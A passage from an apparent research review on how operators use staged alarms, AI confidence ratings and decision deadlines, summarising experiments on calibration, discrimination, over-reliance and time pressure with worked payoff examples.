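The design of the alerts may explain much of the disagreement. In the first cockpit experiment, 78% of ordinary alerts and 81% of top-level alerts in the staged system were true. In the second, the figures were 72% (42 of 58) and 71% (30 of 42). The top level was therefore hardly more reliable than the ordinary alert it replaced, whereas in the chemical plant the share of true alerts rose from 43% to 88%. The pilots could also see the other aircraft for themselves. The cockpit experiments show that a third level can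 be a burden if it adds little information, but they are a weak test of a staged alert whose levels differ clearly in reliability.

A nuclear simulation gave the opposite result under much more favourable conditions. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) asked 60 university students to control water levels, flows and temperatures while monitoring alarms for two faults, a steam line break and a ruptured tube. Ordinary alarms were true half the time. The staged system divided alerts into alarms, 90% of which were true, and warnings, 10% of which were true. Students who acknowledged an alert could see the indicators for that fault and then make a diagnosis.

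Students' ability to pick out true alerts for the first fault rose from 0.47 with ordinary alarms to 0.92 with graded alerts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of this gain came from the experiment's design. Students couldn't tell true ordinary alarms from false ones before opening the indicators, but with graded alerts they would be right 90% of the time if they acknowledged alarms and ignored warnings. The gain shows that students used the labels, which is unsurprising.

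The diagnoses are more informative because students made them after looking at the indicators. Scores rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second. The second fault was harder to diagnose because the first could make the second's indicators misleading. Students seemed to use the alert level as extra evidence when the readings were ambiguous.

Checking an alert against the readings helps only if the two do not share a faulty sensor. With the staged alarms, students who ignored a warning about the first fault tended not to find out whether it had occurred, which made alerts about the second harder to judge. A warning that is usually false may therefore still be worth checking if the result affects other decisions.

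*A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant* (2015) also reports that undergraduates performed better with three-state alarms and trusted them more. Its design is similar enough that it may describe the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### From five-second choices to plant operation

The experiments give fairly good evidence that people respond more to alerts labelled likely and less to alerts labelled unlikely. The pattern appears in several simulations and with different kinds of alarm. But almost all the participants were students, and their sessions were short. None of the experiments shows that staged alerts prevent accidents or improve production in a working plant.

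In the chemical plant experiments where participants could not check the alerts, they had seconds to act and only the light to guide them. This resembles some urgent alarms much more than it resembles a recommendation that waits an hour for approval, when an operator can look at trends and call a colleague. With more time, operators would probably use an alert's level less to decide whether to act immediately and more to decide what to check first.

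Participants also knew more about their alarms than many operators do. They had practised with feedback, and in two of the experiments they knew the exact predictive values. An operator who sees "probable fault" without such figures may take it to mean anything from a 55% to a 95% chance of a fault. To reproduce the experimental conditions, a plant would have to record how many alerts at each level turned out to be true and show operators the results.

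Predictive values from the laboratory don't apply to a plant where faults are rarer. In the chemical plant simulation, 30% of containers were faulty and 88% of red alerts were true. If the same detector, with the same thresholds, monitored equipment that was faulty only 1% of the time, it would still give a red alert for 47% of faults and about 3% of healthy cases. But only about 14% of red alerts and about 1% of yellow alerts would be true.

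A plant could set a higher threshold for red alerts, but this detector would catch even fewer faults at that level. The aviation experiment achieved 88% even though problems occurred in only 1% of seconds, because its simulated detector was far better. Before adding colours to an alarm, engineers should therefore test its scores on the plant's past data to see whether any threshold produces a top level that is reliable and catches most of the serious faults.

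## Confidence ratings shown with each recommendation

An operator who sees a confidence rating on each recommendation could accept highly rated advice immediately and use the time saved to check the rest. Whether this improves decisions depends on the ratings' calibration and their discrimination (how well they separate right advice from wrong), and ratings can have either property without the other.

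### A useful rating and two failures

Suppose software issues 100 recommendations and 75 are right. It marks 60 of the 100 "high" and 40 "low", and 54 of the "high" and 21 of the "low" recommendations are right. As in the earlier illustration, accepting right advice gains 1,000 and accepting wrong advice loses 3,000. An operator who accepts everything gains 75,000 and loses 75,000, for a net of zero. An operator who accepts only the "high" recommendations gains 54,000 and loses 18,000, for a net gain of 36,000.

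The rating helps because 90% of the "high" advice is right but only 52.5% of the "low" advice is, and the break-even probability of 75% lies between them. If right advice gained 3,000 and wrong advice lost 1,000, the break-even probability would be 25%. The operator should then accept all the advice, so the rating would not change any decisions.

One common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means every right recommendation is rated above every wrong one. The ratings in the example score 0.74.

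If the software shows "75%" beside every recommendation and 75 of every 100 are correct, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 and the operator can't tell which 25 to reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in a real AI model, which on some sets of questions was well calibrated on average but gave its right and wrong answers much the same confidence.

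Inflated ratings cause a different problem. Suppose the software labels the same two groups "99%" and "80%" instead of "high" and "low". The discrimination is still 0.74, but both numbers are above the break-even probability, so an operator who believes them will accept every recommendation, and the 36,000 disappears.

Inflated ratings are usually easier to fix than poor discrimination, which usually requires changes to the model or its training. Li and Steyvers (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that engineers can often correct calibration after building a model by comparing its ratings with its results and adjusting the numbers. Here they would relabel "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 53%.

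### Ratings are worth less when operators can check

The rating in the example is worth 36,000 to an operator who can only accept or reject. Suppose instead that the operator can make the perfect check described earlier, which costs 400 each time.

| Policy | Without the rating | With the rating |
|---|---|---|
| No checks possible | 0 | 36,000 (accept "high", reject "low") |
| Checks possible | 35,000 (check everything) | 41,000 (accept "high", check "low") |

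When the operator can check recommendations, the confidence rating adds only 6,000, mostly because the operator can skip checking advice that is very likely to be right. The benefit should therefore be smaller in experiments where participants can examine the underlying data than in those where they have little besides the rating to go on.

### Decisions improve as ratings discriminate better

Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online in the United States to test the effect of discrimination. Participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and chose which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 trials, they learned which colour was correct.

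The researchers also worked out how accurate an ideal decision-maker would be. In the simplest version, a person has a fixed chance h of being right alone, and follows the AI whenever its rating implies a better chance than that. The AI is right with probability θ, and d is the gap between its average ratings for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person's final accuracy is then

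h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The first term covers the trials on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those on which they follow the AI and it is right. The last column of the table uses this formula with h = 55%, the participants' average accuracy before advice.

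| AI's accuracy | Discrimination of its ratings | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Participants made good use of the ratings, although none knew in advance how much to trust them. People with the AI that was right 55% of the time also did significantly better than people whose AI was right 66% of the time but had discrimination of 0.89 or less. A company choosing between two systems for open-loop use should therefore compare their ratings as well as their accuracy. In closed loop, accuracy matters more because no operator uses the ratings.

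The gains were modest unless discrimination was very good. At a discrimination of 0.76, close to the example's 0.74, participants finished only two points above those given useless ratings. Participants also learned what the ratings meant from feedback after every trial, which few plants could offer.

### No overall gain in a vehicle-dispatch task

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested confidence ratings on more complicated advice. The 131 undergraduates (average age 20) each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles each time. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. A recommender named the better vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to agree or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether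 they had been right.

Sixty-seven of the students also saw a rating with each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The other 64 saw no rating. The researchers had explained that the ratings meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and these figures were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, and so were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

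Every student also used two versions of the display. The basic version showed how much weight the recommender gave each factor. The fuller version also showed the recommender's calculations, including the conditions it had considered, so a careful student could spot a missing condition.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rating | 85% | 72% |
| Basic, with rating | 87% | 72% |
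| Fuller reasoning, no rating | 91% | 73% |
| Fuller reasoning, with rating | 91% | 73% |

Showing the rating had no significant overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, but showing the reasoning improved all four. Accuracy improved because students accepted more correct advice. They rejected about as much wrong advice as before, so over-reliance did not fall.

The students paid attention to the ratings. They accepted 91% of correct advice marked "highly confident" and 87% of correct advice marked "somewhat confident". They rejected 64% of wrong advice with the higher rating and 74% with the lower one. Correct decisions took them about 12 seconds with the lower rating and 10 with the higher one. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two levels cancelled out, since each level appeared on half of the missions.

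The rating's limited potential benefit may also matter. Its calculated discrimination is 0.70, lower than in the Li and Steyvers condition that gained two points. Advice at both confidence levels was also right more often than not, and students were choosing between only two vehicles, so a student with no other information should have accepted the advice at either level. The rating could help only by showing students when to rely on their own analysis.

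Without any advice, the students had chosen correctly on about 83% of practice missions, which is better than the recommender. On "highly confident" missions, students with the rating and the basic display chose correctly about 86% of the time, and with the fuller display they reached 90%. Agreeing with every recommendation on those missions would also have given 90%.

The researchers expected a low rating to prompt students to consult the reasoning when it mattered most. They found no sign of this, as the reasoning helped students who also saw ratings no more than it helped those who didn't. This gives a plant that can afford to build only one of the two displays some grounds for starting with the reasoning, although the participants were students with only one task to do.

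### Ratings that are too high or too low

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of misleading confidence ratings. They gave 184 people (average age 29) 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw it again with a simulated AI's answer, marked as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

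The researchers called a rating "calibrated" if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated ratings. On seven others the researchers reversed this, so the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium ratings.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the "calibrated" puzzles and by two points on the "miscalibrated" ones. The larger gain appears in the article's abstract as "+20%", but it is the percentage-point difference between the shares of correct answers before and after advice.

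The experiment tested discrimination, which is how well ratings separate right advice from wrong, rather than calibration. Calibration describes a group of ratings, so advice with a calibrated rating of 80% is still wrong one time in five. In the "calibrated" puzzles, the ratings separated right from wrong perfectly, and in the "miscalibrated" ones they pointed the wrong way. No real system's ratings would fit either extreme, so a plant should not expect a 20-point gain from recalibrating its software.

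Overconfident and underconfident ratings caused opposite errors. The researchers calculated one index for abandoning a right answer after wrong advice, and another for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. An index above 1 means the error was more common than the correct response.

| Rating on the advice | Abandoned a right answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
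|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People were much more likely to ignore correct advice marked as low confidence than to follow wrong advice marked as high confidence. Software that understates its confidence could therefore lead people to ignore a good deal of correct advice, even though understating confidence may seem safer than overstating it. The puzzles differed between conditions and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap may reflect how hard particular puzzles were.

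Participants scored advice as more useful when its confidence rating was high (2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 when it was low). Whether the confidence rating was appropriate made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A vendor that relied on user satisfaction to improve its software could end up inflating the confidence ratings.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that overconfident ratings led people to accept more wrong advice, that underconfident ratings led them to reject more correct advice, and that both reduced how much the AI improved people's accuracy.

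Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people became more accurate when an AI's displayed confidence was higher than its actual confidence. Inflated ratings make people accept more advice, which helps if they were rejecting too much of it. But people would also accept more wrong advice, and operators who discovered the inflation might stop believing the ratings.

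### AI that is better or worse than the person

The usefulness of a confidence rating may also depend on how accurate the AI is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 online workers to identify objects in distorted pictures, first alone and then with an AI's help. Each worker used one of three AIs, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Some workers saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw all 16 possible answers, with darker green showing higher confidence.

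Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best AI and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best AI and 64% with the worst.

Showing confidence also lowered the odds that people switched their answers by 30% with the best AI and raised them by 56% with the worst. People therefore relied less on the best AI, yet their accuracy improved, presumably because they became more selective. The acceptance rate would have been a misleading measure of both results.

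Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate AI misled people because it was also the worst calibrated, but they could not separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The display with shades also showed the AI's second and third choices, so confidence may not account for all the difference.

### Pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice

The most encouraging result with professionals comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

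Pilots with the updated rating had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They judged the aid's accuracy more precisely and more often reversed their first response when that response was not working. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, they were also less likely to follow wrong advice, but many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

Rejecting low-confidence advice made sense in the simulator, where only 25% of it was right, compared with 89% of high-confidence advice. It would have been a mistake in the vehicle task, where 60% of the lower-rated advice was right. In the example at the start of this section, rejecting all the "low" advice is better than accepting it, but nets 5,000 less than checking it.

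On a platform such as Kelvin's, operators could have good reason to reject a recommendation graded 1 out of 4 at one plant but only check it quickly at another, depending on how often recommendations with that grade have been right at each plant.

Rejecting a recommendation is not always the cautious choice, because rejecting a recommended shutdown leaves the equipment running. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) proposes that operators who see a very uncertain prediction should trigger a safety barrier rather than do nothing. This follows from the break-even rule, since a missed hydrogen leak would usually do far more harm than an unnecessary response. The article does not test whether operators would trigger the barrier.

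### Why the results conflict

Other experiments found no benefit even from ratings that were good at separating correct recommendations from incorrect ones. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 people recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", while in the third it gave only the colour.

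Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, whether or not they saw its confidence rating. They would have done better by following the aid every time. Their results were close to what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid on a random 93% of trials, but their detailed pattern of responses did not fit that strategy.

The researchers' method of generating the numbers implies a discrimination of about 0.90, so poor discrimination cannot explain this result. A better explanation is that only 7% of the aid's answers were wrong, so there were few errors to catch by using the number. By the researchers' statistical models, ideal use of the number would have given about 96% accuracy, compared with 95% for ideal use of the colour alone.

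| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Discrimination of the ratings | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | 34% | 0.50 to 0.99 | Rose from 67% to 78% as discrimination improved |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 25% | 0.70 | No significant overall effect |
| Bartlett and McCarley | 7% | 0.90 | No difference |

Based on these figures, ratings seem to improve decisions noticeably only when a fair amount of the advice is wrong and the ratings identify most of the wrong advice. The icing result fits this explanation, because the gap between 89% and 25% is very wide. But the comparison is rough because the tasks differ in many other ways.

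The effect of a rating probably also depends on what else the person can see. The students in the vehicle task had all the data they needed to work out the answer, so a rating could add less. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that staged alerts helped in the chemical plant simulations because participants had a second task, and busy people may depend more on a quick signal. But Li and Steyvers found a benefit without a second task, so workload cannot be the whole explanation.

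In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students clear or poor radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence rating (25%, 50% or 75%) that the image contained a target. The ratings were accurate. When clear images had no target, students wrongly reported a target 26% of the time if the rating was 25%, and 63% if it was 75%. For poor images, the figures were 41% and 81%.

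With poor images, the students also responded to the aid's reputation. Some had heard that it was advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the rating was 75%, students who had heard it was advanced reported a target on about 20 of 24 images, compared with about 18 for the others, although the rating meant the same thing for both groups. A vendor's description of its software may therefore affect how operators interpret its confidence ratings.

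The format of the rating seems to matter less. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), the aid displayed its confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a percentage, words, or words with a graphic. People performed about equally well with all of them. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) tested numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words and cartoon faces in a task about choosing prescription drug plans. None changed trust or performance compared with no display.

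*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged language made people accept less of an AI's advice but did not change their accuracy.

A healthcare experiment in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) had a more positive result. Accuracy rose significantly when people planning meals for diabetes saw the AI's confidence. However, only 18 people used that version, and each had already answered the same question twice, once alone and once with the AI's suggestion, so further thought may also have helped.

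### Evidence from industrial staff

Very few experiments with industrial staff vary a confidence rating. The circuit-board inspection experiment by Senoner and colleagues comes close, because the AI's score worked much like a rating. But every factory worker saw the score, so the experiment could not measure the effect of showing it.

Two industrial studies from 2026 give some idea of what staff want from such systems, although neither tested a confidence rating. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot and camera that inspect kitchen-appliance panels on a working factory line. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the component 82% less often. Several operators were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. Operators who look less at the product are less likely to notice an error, so a misleading rating could do more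 harm.

In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants used either a chatbot or a dashboard. They said they relied on an answer when they could inspect the values behind it, and some worried that the chatbot's answers were plausible but unfounded. This agrees with the vehicle experiment, in which seeing the reasoning helped more than seeing a rating. However, what the chatbot and dashboard participants said they relied on may differ from what they did.

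### Ratings when plant conditions change

A rating that was accurate when engineers installed the software may not stay accurate. As feedstock changes, sensors drift and equipment wears, the software may start to work under conditions that its training data did not cover. The picture experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues provides indirect evidence of this risk. The worst of its three AIs was trained only on ordinary pictures, while the other two also had some training on distorted ones. That AI had the largest calibration error and was the only one whose ratings made people less accurate.

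Calibration can fail even if discrimination stays the same. In the example of 100 recommendations, the software marks 72% of right advice and 24% of wrong advice "high". Suppose these percentages hold, but worn equipment reduces the number of right recommendations from 75 to 50. The software now marks 36 right and 12 wrong recommendations "high", so "high" advice is right 75% of the time instead of 90%. An operator who still accepts all "high" advice gains 36,000 and loses 36,000, so the rating no longer provides any benefit, even though it looks the same on the screen.

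None of these experiments tracked a plant's ratings over months or years, so how quickly calibration decays in practice is unknown. A plant could detect a decline by recording how often advice at each rating turns out to be right, but only after a fair number of cases. If 54 of 60 "high" recommendations were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 80% to 95%, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed.

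The "low" level is harder to monitor. If operators reject every low-confidence recommendation, as many of the pilots did, engineers might not notice that the rating has become too pessimistic unless they test a sample of the rejected recommendations.

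## Decision deadlines and displayed timers

A misleading confidence rating does less harm if the operator has time to check the advice. An expiry time limits how long the operator has to check it, and seeing the expiry time on the screen may also change how the operator works.

The evidence on both effects is indirect, because no published experiment seems to have varied the expiry time shown on a recommendation. Most experiments give people a few seconds for the whole decision. An industrial expiry time can last minutes or hours and applies only to the recommendation, so an operator who lets a recommendation expire can usually still make the same change by hand.

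### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that people accept more advice under a deadline. Checking advice takes longer than accepting it, so people who are short of time would skip the check. This would increase over-reliance and reduce neglect.

The opposite prediction is that people use less advice under a deadline, because understanding a recommendation and comparing it with their own view also takes time. Someone in a hurry may fall back on habit, their first answer or the equipment's current setting, and neglect the recommendation.

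Under the three-zone rule, either prediction can be correct even if the operator is perfectly rational. The table applies the earlier example (a gain of 1,000, a loss of 3,000 and a perfect check costing 400) to 100 recommendations, with and without time to check them.

| Chance that each is right | With time to check | Without time to check | Errors without a check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
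| 60% | Check all, accept 60 | Reject all | 60 right recommendations rejected | Falls from 20,000 to 0 |
| 80% | Check all, accept 80 | Accept all | 20 wrong recommendations accepted | Falls from 40,000 to 20,000 |

The same deadline lowers the acceptance rate from 60% to zero in one case and raises it from 80% to 100% in the other. So if a plant shortens its expiry times and the acceptance rate changes, that change alone doesn't show whether operators are responding badly. Above about 87% confidence, the deadline does no harm because checking isn't worthwhile even without one.

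People in a hurry may choose whichever answer is quickest to reach, without weighing probabilities. That answer is probably the advice if it appears first, or their own view if they have already formed one. Several of the experiments therefore vary whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement.

### Less time to use the same advice

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) used a vehicle-dispatch task like the one in the same laboratory's confidence experiment. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload with the shorter limit.

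Participants also detected fewer of the aid's errors with the shorter limit, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Over-reliance therefore rose, but the effect on neglect is unclear because the summary does not report how often participants rejected correct advice.

Some participants saw more of the aid's reasoning, which made them more accurate but did not prevent the loss from time pressure. This is unsurprising, because explanations take time to read. In the confidence experiment, which had a 25-second limit, correct decisions took 10 to 12 seconds on average. If people worked at a similar pace here, a 12-second limit would have cut short many of their slower decisions. Explanations may still be worth adding to a recommendation with a short expiry time, but operators also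 need enough time to check the recommendation.

Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested time pressure in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants inspected X-ray images for 9 or 4.5 seconds. They worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

| When the advice appeared | Effect of the shorter time without an aid | Effect of the shorter time with an aid |
|---|---|---|
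| Before the person's own inspection | Worse performance | Worse performance |
| After the person's own inspection | Worse performance | No loss found |

Showing the advice second seems to have protected people from the effect of having less time. But in both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, and time pressure never improved their overall performance. Salatino and colleagues also report that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, but they don't give the rate at which this happened or the rate at which participants rejected correct ones.

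A plant could copy the better arrangement by showing operators the relevant trends and asking for their own view before revealing the recommended value. This would take longer, so it suits recommendations that operators have plenty of time to consider.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) measured checking more directly in two experiments. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, and the researchers tracked their mouse movements to measure how much of the image they searched. Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had an aid. Time pressure reduced accuracy among people without an aid, but not among those with a highly reliable one.

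People checked less and followed the advice, which fits the first prediction. But they were still less accurate than the aid alone, so their departures from its advice must have done more harm than good on average. Time pressure had therefore not eliminated neglect.

In an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. With less time, they followed its advice more and did at least as well as the aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes that result and reports a further experiment, which suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. A deadline can therefore make people less likely to ignore advice, but this is useful only if the software is more accurate than their own judgement. A plant would usually do better to show operators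 the evidence for the software's accuracy than to hurry them.

### A timer that people could ignore

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a displayed timer by itself. Online participants in the United States solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. Some saw a timer that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. Its text turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, after which it showed negative numbers, but participants could spend longer on a puzzle if they liked. A second timer showed the time left in the session. Sessions were the same length for participants who saw no timers.

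An AI recommended the best medicine on 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one on 20%, and a wrong one on 20%. The researchers counted following inferior or wrong advice as over-reliance. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The recommended time for this second step was 20 seconds.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. The table shows the averages without timers first, then with them. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy.

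| | Time per puzzle | Inferior or wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 seconds | Not applicable | 66% → 51% |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 seconds | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
| Advice after own answer | 79 → 55 seconds | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% |

Over-reliance rose significantly when the advice came first. It rose less when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues describe that increase as marginal. They do not report how often people rejected the best medicine, so the experiment does not show whether under-reliance also changed.

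When participants saw the advice first, they took 41 seconds on average, well under the timer's recommended 60. The countdown for the whole session and a bonus for top performers probably contributed, but a displayed time may still affect people's pace well before it runs out.

Following the AI more often may have been reasonable, because its advice helped more when the timers were on. Without advice, the timers lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Advice shown first raised accuracy by 23 points with timers and 11 points without them. With timers, participants who saw the advice first also solved puzzles almost twice as fast, though their accuracy fell by about three points. A plant operator benefits from this speed only if there is other useful work to do, and one wrong pressure setting could cancel out the gain from many quick decisions.

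An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them. The difference was not significant, probably because people who had worked with the timers kept the same pace after the timers disappeared. If operators respond the same way, a countdown on urgent recommendations could also make them rush recommendations that have hours left.

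How much each person over-relied was fairly stable within a session. In an exploratory analysis of people who saw a mixture of formats under time pressure, the half who over-relied most were right on 55% of hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they made their own judgement first. The other half did about equally well with both formats and were faster when they saw the advice first. Asking every operator to record a judgement before seeing the advice might therefore slow some of them down for little benefit.

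### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The best evidence from professionals comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a visible ten-second countdown limited the time. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

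The table shows how the countdown affected the results. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
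| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

For the overturned cases, a judgement counted as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. The countdown did not make these reversals more common, but participants gave the AI's estimate significantly more weight under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made over-reliance more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition, with widely varying errors.

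Participants also moved to the AI's side of the threshold when the AI was right, which corrected 29 judgements across both conditions, compared with the 38 that wrong advice overturned. Rosbach and colleagues do not separately report how often participants rejected correct advice. Some changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate when asked two weeks apart.

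More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, but the experiment can't show whether this made them better at telling right advice from wrong. Experienced plant operators might also give AI advice less weight.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes closely related research on pathologists, possibly with the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. It found that under time pressure, the distance between the AI's estimate and the pathologist's own had less influence on how closely pathologists followed the AI. This is a concern for plants because a large gap between an operator's expectation and a recommended value is one of the simplest warnings that something needs checking.

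The pathologists had no time limit when the countdown was absent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a timer from the effect of having only ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in real laboratories comes mostly from the number of cases rather than a fixed countdown.

### Less time to reconsider

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found support for the second prediction. Their participants solved spatial puzzles or estimated how many objects they saw. Each gave a first answer alone, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers separately varied the time allowed for the first answer and for considering the suggestion.

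People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers.

This result fits the idea that people under pressure choose the answer they can reach fastest. The participants already had an answer, so keeping it took no effort. The idea also fits the puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, where the timer increased over-reliance most when the advice came first. But it does not explain why over-reliance also rose slightly when the advice came second.

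An industrial operator is often in a similar position to Cao and colleagues' participants, because the equipment is already running at some setting and leaving it there takes no effort. Laboratory tasks usually force people to choose an answer, while an operator can ignore a recommendation until it expires. A short expiry time could therefore lead plant operators to neglect more recommendations than most of these experiments suggest.

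Salatino and colleagues used a time limit that more closely resembles an expiry time. In their study, 36 cadets and officers at a Belgian military academy had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch each simulated drone attack. If they did not respond in time, the next scenario began. In half of the conditions, an AI gave advice after participants had read the scenario.

The researchers expected more over-reliance when participants had four seconds to decide, but they reported no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. They did not report how often participants followed the advice or how many decisions timed out, so the experiment does not show which prediction is right. The number of timed-out decisions would have been especially useful because it would show whether a tight limit leads people to answer hastily or not at all.

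Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the shorter limit. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 71 with four seconds and 73 with fifteen. Working with the AI made a larger difference, lowering the average from 75 to 69. Participants' actual decisions did not follow the same pattern as these ratings.

### Busy workers who were slow to use advice

A plant may expect recommendations to speed up decisions, and set expiry times accordingly. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, tested whether people use advice to work faster. They ran a laboratory experiment with about 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

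For each simulated customer, the participants saw ratings of four jokes and recommended one of eight others. The instructions, in the online appendix *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, describe five rounds of five minutes each. In the busier condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Participants earned money for well-liked jokes and a bonus for serving customers quickly. They could see the time left in the round and click a button to get an algorithm's choice.

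At that rate, about 37 customers arrive in a round. Someone who takes ten seconds per customer can serve only 30, so the queue keeps growing. Accepting the algorithm's choice immediately would have been an obvious way to keep up.

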